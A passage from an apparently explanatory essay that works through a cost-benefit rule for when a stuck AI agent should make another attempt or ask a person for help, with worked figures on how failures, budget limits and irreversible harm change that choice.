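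As with the failure detectors, the guarantee does not cover unfamiliar conditions. It also counts all mistakes equally, however harmful they are. A 10 percent error rate may be acceptable when choosing between two plastic bowls but not when one of them is metal.

### A decision rule

A rule for a stuck agent should take those differences into account. Suppose that a person would be able to solve the problem, and let H be the cost of that person's time, including any delay while the agent waits for an answer. One more attempt by the agent costs c and succeeds with probability p, which makes the question unnecessary. It also has a probability h of doing harm that nobody can undo, at a cost of K. The attempt is worthwhile if

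p × H > c + h × K.

The remaining budget must also cover both the attempt and the work that would still follow the person's answer.

In the document example, fifteen minutes of an editor's time at $80 an hour costs $20, and nothing has left the agent's workspace yet, so h is zero. The other figures are invented.

| Option | Chance of success | Cost | Gain compared with asking now |
|---|---|---|---|
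| Return to A and repeat the same edit | 5% | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Return to A and try a different edit | 30% | $2 | $4 |
| Restart the whole task | 35% | $12 | −$5 |

The agent should return to A and try a different edit. Restarting has the best chance of success but costs too much.

Each failure should lower the agent's estimate of its chance of success on the next attempt, because it suggests that the problem may be beyond the agent. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the agent can solve the problem, and that if it can, each attempt works 60 percent of the time. The chance of success is 30 percent on the first attempt, 17 percent on the second if the first fails, and 8 percent on the third if both fail. If a success is worth $20 and each attempt costs $2, the expected gain falls from $4 to $1.43 and then to a loss of $0.34, so the agent should ask for help after two failed attempts.

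An agent with a small budget may need to ask for help sooner. If it has $7 left and would need $4 to finish the work after getting an answer, it can afford only one attempt before asking. A second would leave $3, which is too little to finish the work even with the editor's answer.

Irreversible effects matter more than any of this. Suppose each attempt also sends the result to customers, with a 2 percent chance of an error that costs $1,000. The right side of the rule rises from $2 to $22, while the left side stays at $6, so the agent should ask before the first attempt. It would be better still for the agent to edit a draft as before and ask for confirmation only when it is ready to send. If checking the draft takes 90 seconds of the editor's time, worth $2, and would catch the error, the confirmation pays for itself whenever the chance of an error is above 0.2 percent.

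When many agents need the same few people, they wait longer for help and H rises. The rule then favours further attempts, which is reasonable if those attempts are harmless. If they could do lasting damage and nobody is free to help, the agent should pause in a safe state.

The hardest number to obtain is p. In the example, the agent should ask for help at once if its first attempt has less than a 10 percent chance of success, so an agent that overestimates its chances will ask too late. The calibration measure from Rabanser and colleagues would at least detect this bias. Operators can also estimate p from their records instead of relying on the agent's estimate. If 200 similar tasks had already failed twice and the third attempt succeeded in 16 of them, p for a third attempt is about 8 percent.
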